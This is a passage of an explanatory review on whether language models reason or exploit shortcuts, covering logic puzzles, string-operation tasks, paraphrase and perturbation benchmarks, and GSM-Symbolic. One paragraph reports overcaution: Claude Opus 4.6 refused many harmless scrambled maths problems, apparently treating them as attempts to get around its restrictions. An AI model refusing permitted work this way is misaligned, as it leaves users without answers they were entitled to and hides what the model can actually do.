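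The number of rules is part of the explanation. Adding a rule can make a new proof possible but can never undo an existing one, so the answer is more often yes in problems with many rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes in about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80. A model can therefore beat guessing just by counting rules. The relationship between rule count and answer is different in the answers-first data, so a model that learns to rely on counting in one set is misled in the other.

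To check whether BERT used this cue, the researchers generated ten times as many rules-first problems and discarded most of them, so that yes and no answers were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced set, which suggests that it used the number of rules or something closely tied to it. A model trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step answers-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

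Removing every such cue is impractical, because cues are stronger in combination. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, the answer is yes 90.8% of the time. If we also restrict the average rule length to a narrow range, this rises to 97.5%, and with exactly 58 rules it reaches 99.1%. Only 0.9% of problems in that last group have the answer no, so the researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many problems (0.5/0.009) to make them half of a group of the same size. There are also many cues that nobody has thought to measure.

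Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This conclusion fits the model trained on answers-first data, which was close to guessing after two steps. It is too strong for the other model, which solved 99.3% of two-step problems and 96.0% of three-step problems in the unfamiliar set. Counting the rules in each problem could not produce that accuracy. This model may have learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs while relying on statistical cues for long ones.

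### Written steps that copy a familiar pattern

BERT had to answer in a single pass, but the models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) write out their steps. The researchers trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles that apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to replace and then move, the model should write NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

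The models got everything right on familiar pairs of operations. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. A model trained only on replace-then-move shows how this can happen. When asked to replace twice, starting from HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC but then moved a letter, giving HFCU, instead of replacing again to get HUSP.

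Even the training set with three pairs allowed a shortcut that worked on every training puzzle. If the missing pair is replace-replace, every training puzzle that starts with a replacement continues with a move, so the model can solve those puzzles without reading the second instruction. The failure shows that the model took the shortcut, but its training would not have penalised it for doing so.

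A shortcut of this kind can also produce correct answers to unfamiliar problems. Models trained only on replace-then-move got every final answer right on move-then-replace, but every intermediate string wrong. They were still replacing first and then moving, which gives the same final answer. With moving and reversing, where the order affects the result, accuracy was 0%. Anyone checking only the final answers in the first test would have concluded that the models had learned to combine the operations in a new order.

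Changes in length reduced accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, often because they still wrote four letters. The researchers also trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step puzzles. Both solved all the two-step puzzles, but none of the one-step puzzles and almost none of the three-step ones.

To change the format, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. At a noise level of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. This drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut because some of these changes alter the problem. For example, no procedure can recover a letter that has been replaced by a meaningless symbol.

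Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much error a change of distribution can cause:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

R_test is the expected error on test problems, R̂_train is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A large Δ allows a high test error but doesn't imply one. For example, the height search makes no errors however the puzzles change. If the test problems could never have appeared in training, as with the missing pairs, then Δ = 1 and the upper limit on R_test is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the failures, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

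The models recovered quickly after further training that included about 0.015% of the unseen data. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch, because it only slightly widens the range of familiar problems. The quick recovery also suggests that gaps in the training data mattered more than any fixed limit of the networks.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (November 2026) found much better results on similar puzzles in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-4B, an existing model with about 4 billion parameters, to apply five operations to strings of Greek letters: reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing repeats and moving the first letter to the end. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the operations still to do. The table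 shows its accuracy, in percent, on chains of different lengths.

| Training chains | Writes steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 3 steps | No | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

In another experiment, they kept one operation out of all the longer training chains, so that the model saw it only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. If the test chains mixed all five operations at random, only about 13% of them would lack that operation, so the model must have solved many chains that used it in a new combination.

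Liang and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a long problem can be unfamiliar although each of its steps is familiar. They prove that

R ≤ (Bk/log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where R is the expected error on the final answer, Rᵢ the expected error on step i, T the number of steps and k the number of tokens the model writes per step. The idea is that a wrong answer requires at least one wrong step, so a model that rarely goes wrong on any step rarely goes wrong overall. This works only if the model writes down everything the next step needs. When the researchers stopped it from keeping a full record of the string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

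Even with the full record, the model was less reliable per step on longer chains. The model trained on three-step chains scored 99.33% on chains of that length. At the same reliability per step, it would have scored 0.9933³, or about 98%, on nine-step chains, but it scored 79%. Later steps may be harder because doubling letters makes the strings longer.

Starting from an existing model can't fully explain why these models did so much better than the ones Zhao and colleagues tested, because LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored only 8.5% and 0.01% on the missing pair. The training chains with five operations were more varied, so training more strongly favored reading each instruction. Qwen3-4B's prompts also included a worked example, but this made only a modest difference, as removing it lowered the three-step model's accuracy at seven steps from 89% to 83%. Neither study varied the number of operations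 in training while keeping everything else the same, so we can't say how much the greater variety contributed.

Liang and colleagues found little effect on school mathematics problems too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 problems that differed in topic, number of steps or size of answer from those in GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems. The model scored about 79% on GSM8K in each case, the same as after training on a random selection. But all the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K, so the shift was mild.

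### Memorised exceptions alongside a rule

A model can learn a rule and also memorise cases that break it. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. They judged the network by the first digit of its answer. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct digit for almost all the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. Soon afterwards it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right.

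So finding that a model gave a memorised answer doesn't show that it couldn't have computed the correct one. In about half the memorised cases in this network, the correct first digit was readable from an intermediate layer before the last layer replaced it.

These exceptions did little harm because they were random. The network had to store each one separately, and none helped with any other sum. By contrast, a cue like word overlap gives the right answer to many training questions, so a network can learn it instead of the rule. Du and colleagues also note that too many wrong answers would stop a network from learning the rule, and that in some other experiments networks memorise first and learn the rule much later.

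### Training on many small grammars

The logic problems and letter puzzles had fixed regularities that a model could exploit. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead changed the rules from task to task during training. They trained a network with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network saw 14 instructions in made-up words with the correct responses, then had to respond to new instructions. In one grammar, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. The words mean something else in the next task, so the network can't rely on remembered meanings and has to work out the new ones from the examples and combine them.

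The best of ten training runs produced a network that got every instruction right on a grammar it had never seen, when it gave its most probable response. When the researchers instead sampled its responses in proportion to their probabilities, the network got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. On instructions that needed longer responses than any of the examples, the network got 77.8% right and the people got 72.5%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training.

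Lake and Baroni then used a similar method on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data shows "jump" only on its own, and the test uses it in longer commands. A network with ordinary training got 99.27% of those longer commands wrong, while one trained with their method got 0.22% wrong. This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks can be systematic but needn't be, because the same kind of network was systematic or not depending on its training. Lake and Baroni's method still failed every time when SCAN required longer sequences of actions than the training data contained.

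### What small models can tell us about large ones

Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works for new tasks of the kinds a network has practised, but not for other kinds. This suggests an objection to drawing conclusions about large models from small ones. A large language model trains on such varied text that it may be familiar with problems that are entirely new to a small network. A network that has seen only two-step puzzles may fail on one-step puzzles, but a large model has trained on problems of many lengths. It may therefore fail much less often than the scores of 0% suggest.

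Zhao and colleagues tried to meet this objection by including LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but they trained both models on a narrow set of puzzles for 24,000 steps before testing them. The results therefore show what narrow training can do to a broadly trained model, not how the model handles unfamiliar problems without that training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't measure how far a test departs from a commercial model's training data.

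The objection also makes success harder to interpret. If broad training makes most problems familiar, a large model may do well on a test that looks new to us without going beyond the kinds of problems it was trained on. This matters if we want to know whether the model reasons systematically on problems outside its training, such as much longer ones, though it may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers to ordinary questions.

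Small models are most useful for finding causes. Because researchers can change the training data and keep the network the same, they can show that a cue in the data led to an error, as Zhang and colleagues did by balancing the number of rules. They can also show what is possible, for example that training can miss a solution the network could represent. But these experiments don't show how often a particular large model uses shortcuts, or which ones. None of them used reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, and Liang and colleagues explicitly leave it out of their theory. To find out what a large model does, testers have to vary the questions they give the finished model.

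## Rewording a question without changing its answer

The mildest changes to a question keep its correct answer the same. Testers paraphrase sentences, reorder premises, change the layout, add typing errors, or encode the text and tell the model how to decode it. If the model then gives a different answer, it may have relied on a cue that the change removed, had trouble reading the new version, or made a random error.

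Language models from before 2025 were often very sensitive to changes that left a question's answer the same. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting alone could move accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. The same year, Chen and colleagues found that reordering the premises of deductive problems cut accuracy by more than 30%. Golsefid tested four later models on reworded versions of 100 school mathematics problems, and the stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout well.

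### Checking that the answer stays the same

A drop in accuracy is evidence about the model only if the reworded question still has the same answer. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models paraphrase school science questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. But the program that screened the paraphrases rejected only those that were empty, unchanged or much too short. It did not check whether the meaning had stayed the same. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found cases where the model had added or left out information. Some of the drop may therefore come from questions whose answers had changed.

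Golsefid used stricter checks. Each rewording had to keep every number, and a language model had to confirm that the new text implied the original. The implication check catches a lost fact but not an added one. If we add "and drops 2" to the problem about the baker who sells 5 rolls, the new text still implies everything in the original, but the number of rolls left is different. Golsefid covered this gap with a second check, in which a language model judged whether the content and answer were unchanged.

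Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also had three human experts examine questions with typing errors, deleted function words, and merged or split words in *Brittlebench*. A language model, which agreed with the experts 94% of the time, then judged a larger sample of 2,400 questions and found only five in which the change had destroyed crucial information. The rare failures involved words that carry logic or quantity, such as "greater than".

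Testers can avoid paraphrasing by having a program write both versions from the same facts. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for puzzles about people standing in a line. The sample prompt in their paper contains a mistake. The question is whether Heather is in front of Michelle, and one of the seven premises is "Mark is behind Donna" when it should be "Donna is behind Mark". As printed, the premises don't determine the answer. The mistake is probably confined to the sample, because GPT-4.1 solved at least 98% of the reworded puzzles with 4 to 16 people, which would hardly be possible if the program regularly reversed premises.

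### Problems in code

The strictest check is to use only changes that a program can undo. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 such changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding American high school mathematics competition. Some are verbal, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or writing "most" and stating that it means "least". Others reverse the letters of each word, interleave two problems, or write the text into a grid that must be read back and forth. The prompt gives the decoding rule for every change except "not not", which needs no explanation. A script confirmed that every change could be reversed to recover the original text exactly.

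GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3 points across the 13 changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. Some open models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost far more, including Qwen3-30B (47 points) and Nemotron-7B (53). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. We can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have solved the problem.

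The open models' losses are also hard to interpret because a model has to decode the problem before solving it, and the score doesn't show which step failed. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Writing a sentence in columns breaks up the tokens a language model normally reads. Running out of tokens also counted as failure. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems and wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on each, with a limit of about 32,000.

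Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard way of presenting problems. Their results support a narrower claim, that these models often can't solve a problem they first have to unscramble. All the models did relatively well on the verbal changes, which are the closest to ordinary rewording. A tester could separate unscrambling from solving by asking the model to write out the unscrambled problem, and then counting wrong answers only where it had unscrambled the problem correctly.

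The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models can decode and solve a problem in one go, which is impressive, but those losses are weaker evidence against recall. The model is instructed to reconstruct the original problem before solving it, so a model that had seen the problem in training would soon have the familiar wording in its own chain of thought.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

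Romanou and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from the wording. They gave each model many versions of each question and recorded a result Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y, a measure of how much the results vary, splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

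V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores. V_prompt is the variance of scores among the versions of a single question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by Var(Y).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in every version, and each of the other 20 right in half of its versions. Its accuracy is 90%, so Var(Y) is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The 20 unstable questions each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the others have none, so V_prompt is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05/0.09, or 56%.

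The score was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. It describes the pattern of a model's errors, not how many it makes. The reasoner from earlier, which gets any wording right 97% of the time and slips at random, has a brittleness of 100% because all its questions have the same expected score, which makes V_item zero. A model that always gets the same half of the questions wrong has a brittleness of zero. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that, because they ran each version only once, V_prompt includes random variation as well as the effect of wording.

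The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5, and at most 1.2 for the open models. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Damage to individual words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. But this damage was severe. The default setting for typing errors gave each word a 50% chance of containing one, which makes text harder to read whether or not the model reasons.

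Adding a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as altered even if only two nearly equal models trade places, so this result gives more reason to distrust small differences on leaderboards than to think the models used shortcuts.

### Right under every presentation

Jiang and Zhai start from the competence a test is supposed to measure, and ask what a model that had it would have to do. They call their method competence-based evaluation. A program generates problems that all follow the same rule, at any size, and writes each in several presentations with the same answer. Let C_k be 1 if the model answers presentation k correctly and 0 otherwise. The model meets the condition on a problem if

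C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1,

and it has to do so on every problem at every size. No finite test can establish that, but one failure refutes it.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict to test competence, because a single performance error is enough to fail it. A more useful measure is how often a model meets the condition, and how that rate changes as the problems get larger.

With two presentations, each problem has one of three outcomes. R is the share of problems where both answers are right, D the share where both are wrong, and U the share where exactly one is right. These add up to 1. Because a split pair contains one right answer out of two,

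mean accuracy = R + U/2.

R is the model's robust correctness and, for yes-or-no questions, R + D is its invariance. Neither can be calculated from accuracy alone. For example, GPT-5-mini had similar scores on the original puzzles (70%) and the reworded ones (72%), but those scores are compatible with any R from 42% to 70%. R was about 55%, because 278 answers changed from right to wrong. Another 314 changed from wrong to right.

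Each puzzle describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people. Each premise compares two neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question is whether one named person is in front of another. The second presentation turns some premises around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the premises and the list of names. The table gives results in percent for a few cases, each based on 200 pairs. The last column multiplies the accuracies on the two presentations, which gives the value R would have if success on one were independent of success on the other. The shares for GPT-5.4 are derived from its accuracies and its rate of agreement.

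| Model and size of puzzle | Mean accuracy | R | D | U | R if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 4 people | 98.3 | 97.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 people | 73.1 | 56.8 | 10.5 | 32.7 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort, 2,048 people | 58.8 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort, 2,048 people | 79.5 | 63.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 | 61 |

On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 56.8% of the time and exactly one right 32.7% of the time, for a mean accuracy of about 73%. If the two results were independent, it would get both right 53% of the time, so they were only weakly related. GPT-4.1 solved about 69% of the reworded versions overall, and about 73% of those whose original it had solved. The relationship would be much stronger for a model that applied a reliable procedure to some puzzles and guessed on the rest.

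GPT-4.1 had to answer at once, without working through a chain of a thousand links. The results of GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, depended heavily on how much it wrote. On puzzles with up to 1,024 people, it got 77% of the originals right with no reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort. With high effort, it also got 99.4% of the reworded versions right and gave the same answer to both versions 99.4% of the time. So on these puzzles, the inconsistency almost disappeared once the model could work through its answer.

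The gap returned at 2,048 people. With high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94% of the originals right but only 65% of the reworded versions. Random slips alone can't explain a gap of that size, because they would affect both versions about equally. The gap can't be attributed to length alone either, because Jiang and Zhai's program also changed how it reworded the puzzles. The reworded premises all described one end of the line in GPT-5.4's shorter puzzles, but were scattered at random in the longest ones. Scattering them in the shorter puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on reworded versions from 83% to 75% when it answered without reasoning. Jiang and Zhai don't report high-effort results for short puzzles with scattered rewording, which would help separate the effect of length from the effect of scattering.

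Low effort produced a different kind of failure. At 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time, more often than with high effort, but in almost a third of the pairs it was wrong both times. Jiang and Zhai correct for this by comparing invariance, ι, with the agreement one would expect from a model that merely favours one answer. If it says yes with probability q, two unrelated answers agree with probability

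ι_e = q² + (1 − q)²,

and the corrected score is κ = (ι − ι_e)/(1 − ι_e). Here κ was 0.05, which means that GPT-5.4 gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time. Two unrelated answers would then agree about 82% of the time anyway. It also wrote an average of only 910 tokens on the reworded versions, less than one for each person in the line.

### Which changes matter, and a cue they leave in place

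Jiang and Zhai also tested separately the two changes they had combined. Shuffling the premises left accuracy at 93% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for GPT-5, so the large effects of premise order that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 did not appear here. Turning all the premises around lowered accuracy to 84% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5. Both models still had trouble with the word "behind".

Vocabulary mattered even more. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93% to 71%. It answered yes to 78% of them, although the correct answer was yes for only half. Its accuracy on the reworded versions was higher, at 84%. Rewording would therefore have appeared to lower accuracy if the test had started from the other version.

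Every puzzle also has a shortcut that rewording can't remove. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. Only one premise mentions the person at the front, and it always places that person ahead of somebody. In the sample prompt, "Heather is in front of Charles" is the only premise about Heather, and it alone is enough to answer the question. The reworded version, "Charles is behind Heather", would also be enough. A model can therefore solve a puzzle with 1,024 people by finding one sentence, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect score doesn't show that it followed the chain, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would remove the shortcut, because each of them appears in one premise as the person ahead and in another as the person behind.

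The shortcut also means that when a model gets these puzzles wrong, it has failed at something easier than a long chain of inference, perhaps finding a name in a long text.

An earlier version of the program left a second cue by listing the names in the order in which the people stood. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on these puzzles, and it then got at least 99.9% of them right in both presentations. When they shuffled the list, its accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%, only slightly better than before the training. They credit matched presentations with revealing the fault, and argue that testers needn't know which feature a model exploits as long as they change the surface of the text. But the first pair of presentations did change the surface, and the model passed with almost perfect consistency until the list itself was changed.

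### The worst of many wordings

The more wordings a tester tries, the harder it is for a model to answer all of them correctly. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with many rewordings of each problem. Phi-4, one of the strongest of the eight, got 93.4% of the GSM8K problems right as published. It got 99.2% right in at least one wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording.

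Phi-4's robust correctness would fall well below 93% even if no wording were harder than any other. If it got each wording right 93.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right with probability 0.934¹⁶, or about a third, which is close to the 38% it scored.

The number of wordings therefore matters, and the paper is unclear about it. Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem across the three benchmarks, ranging from 3 to 92, and say that MMLU had more than the other two. Elsewhere they say that their results use roughly 13 per problem, and they give no separate figure for GSM8K. If 13 is right, each problem has 14 wordings including the original, and 0.934¹⁴ is 0.38, almost exactly Phi-4's score. With 20 rewordings plus the original, independent errors would leave only 24% of problems correct in every wording.

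Wording may still have affected Phi-4. Some problems are harder than others, and if a model's failures are concentrated on the hard ones, it will answer more problems correctly in every wording than if they were spread evenly. So if Phi-4 were equally accurate on all 14 wordings, we should expect a score somewhat above 38%. It probably did worse on the rewordings than on the originals, but by much less than the 55-point fall in its score.

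Thakur and colleagues argue that chance played no part, because they ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. This rules out random differences between two runs of the same prompt. But if two answers are almost equally probable, any change to the text can change which one the model gives, even a change that nobody would call a rewording. Adding whitespace alone made 11.7% of the correct answers wrong across all the models and benchmarks.

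Some rewordings did far more damage than that, and they were largely the same ones across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Independent errors wouldn't produce such a high correlation. The most damaging kind of rewording, which splits a problem into a series of smaller questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones.

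But the models might also agree because that kind of rewording makes the problem unanswerable. One original problem says that the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second, and asks for the total thickness of all four. The reworded version, which the paper prints in abridged form, asks "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?" Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, and this was counted as an error. Phi-4 was right if the full rewording turned the facts into questions without stating them elsewhere. The list of rewordings also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity". Only language models checked whether the answers were still the same. Using different models to write, check and grade lowered the average share of problems lost to rewording from 46% to between 34% and 36%.

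The paper also concludes that the best models are the ones whose scores depend most on wording. Above 60% accuracy, models always lost more right answers to rewording than they gained, and the difference rose almost linearly with accuracy. Most of that is arithmetic, because a strong model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Suppose a rewording switches every answer from right to wrong, or wrong to right, with the same probability f. A model with accuracy a loses fa and gains f(1 − a), so the difference is f(2a − 1), which is linear in a.

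Measuring losses as a share of the problems each model originally solved reverses the conclusion. Of the GSM8K problems that Phi-4 solved as published, 59% had at least one rewording that it got wrong. Mistral-7B solved only 48.4% of the problems as published, and 94% of those had at least one rewording that it got wrong.

Even so, trying several wordings is worthwhile. Of the problems on which a model's result changed under the full set of rewordings, a single rewording picked at random exposed only 30%, while five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. But scores for robust correctness are comparable only if they come from about the same number of wordings, and readers can't interpret a score if the report omits that number.

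### Predicting which answers will survive

Testing many wordings takes many model runs, so it would help to know in advance which correct answers depend on the wording. A 2026 competition, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, asked entrants to predict this from the model itself. The organisers took problems that a model always solved and changed them in seven ways. They called an answer robust if no change lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if at least one lowered it by 25 or more.

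Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that the easier problems would be the robust ones. They measured difficulty with a probe, a simple formula applied to the activity inside a network. Before the model wrote anything, the probe estimated how long it would reason about the problem. On 34 labelled cases from small models, predictions based on the probe were right 28 times, compared with 24 for predictions based on question length and 18 for always making the same prediction for a given model.

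This evidence is promising but thin. Ishraq and colleagues had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should be more robust, and on 14 cases they hadn't seen, the probe was right 10 times and the fixed predictions 9 times. The relation also reversed between collections. The probe rated a robust problem as easier than a spurious one in 88% of pairs from the competition's olympiad problems, but in only 35% of pairs from MATH, a large set of school competition problems. One likely reason is that a single kind of rewriting decided most of the MATH labels, and easy problems had been rewritten that way more often than hard ones.

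The labels also provide little evidence about rewording. One of the seven changes adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. In a sample of only seven olympiad problems, this change was decisive in 43% of cases, while paraphrases, typing errors and other surface changes were decisive in 10% or fewer. Models that solve a hard problem every time seldom fail when it is rephrased, which fits the small effects of paraphrasing that Golsefid and Romanou and colleagues found.

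### A baseline for random variation

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so a tester needs to measure how often this happens to know how much of the disagreement between two wordings comes from the wording. Jiang and Zhai measured it by sending each original prompt a second time. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% when the second prompt was the reworded version. All six models compared this way agreed less across wordings than across repeats, by 6 to 11 percentage points, so wording had a real effect. But the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed its answer on 35% of identical prompts and 43% of reworded ones, so most of its inconsistency did not come from the rewording.

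These figures combine puzzles of all sizes, so they are limited evidence about the hardest ones. GPT-4.1 gave different answers on 3.6% of repeats and 12.1% of reworded pairs. If the same ratio held for puzzles with 1,024 people, where 32.7% of reworded pairs split, ordinary variation would account for about 10 of those 32.7 percentage points. The true figure could be quite different, and measuring it would require repeats at that size.

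The effect of training is also easy to misread without such a baseline. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on other relations, such as "older than", and then tested it on people in a line. Its agreement across wordings rose from 57% to 73%, while its agreement on identical prompts rose from 65% to 94%. The training had removed most of the random variation, and much more of the remaining inconsistency depended on the wording. The gap between the two kinds of agreement grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

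A fair baseline also has to repeat both versions of the question. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the originals, and they point out that a model may be less certain about the reworded version. Its answers to that version would then vary even with the wording fixed, and the comparison would count this variation as an effect of the rewording.

For a score like Phi-4's, the baseline needs as many attempts as there are wordings. A tester could ask each GSM8K problem 14 times as published, at a temperature above 0, and record the percentage of problems for which all 14 answers are right. She could then ask 14 different wordings of each problem once, at the same temperature. If the first score were 85% and the second 38%, the wording would cause most of the failures. If the first were 45%, most would be due to chance. At temperature 0, repeated answers would be nearly identical, so she could replace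 the repeats with 14 trivial variants, such as different amounts of whitespace. Someone should also read the rewordings that the model failed, because if one has lost a number, the wrong answer will look like a failure of reasoning however many times the tester repeats the question.

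## Changing the numbers and adding irrelevant facts

A model that has memorized the answer to a problem can still answer correctly after any rewording that keeps the answer the same. Changing the numbers makes the memorized answer wrong, but the same method still works. Testers can also add an irrelevant fact, which doesn't change the answer but requires the model to work out which facts to use.

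In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the numbers in problems from GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics, and added irrelevant facts. They turned 100 problems into templates, each with blanks for the names and numbers, and with conditions that keep the answer correct. In one problem, Sophie has three kinds of toys for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the toys to a known total. The question is how many balls came in the tube. The published template picks a name and a relative at random, and takes each of the three toy counts from between 5 and 100, the number of balls from between 85 and 200, and the total from between 100 and 500. The table shows the original problem and two instances that this template can produce.

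| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Sophie and her nephew | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Maria and her cousin | 40 | 25 | 12 | 167 | 90 |
| Leila and her brother | 72 | 58 | 91 | 357 | 136 |

Adding up the known toys and subtracting the sum from the total solves all three. A model that had only learned this formula would also pass, as with the baker's rolls.

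Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 instances of each template, which gave them 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between the best and worst set of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the new instances than on the original problems. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%.

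Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. But the comparison between names and numbers doesn't separate recall from trouble with arithmetic. A remembered answer is still right when only the names change and wrong when the numbers change, but the new arithmetic may also be harder.

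### Chance and larger numbers

Some spread between sets is unavoidable. If a model has an 82% chance of solving any given problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18), or about 3.8 points, and the best of 50 sets would typically beat the worst by about 17 points. Phi-3.5-mini's gap of 15 points is no larger than that. A statistical critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, makes this argument and finds that the scores varied less than chance alone would predict. That is probably because some templates are easy and others hard in every set. The spread does show that a model can solve one instance of a template and miss another, but the same is true of a person who uses the right method and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

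The average drop needs a different explanation, and the critique suggests that larger numbers may be the cause. Sophie's template cannot produce the problem it was based on, because the original total, 62, and answer, 14, both lie outside its ranges. The template's numbers are larger, and small models make more mistakes with larger numbers. Based on tests of plain addition, the critique estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9.

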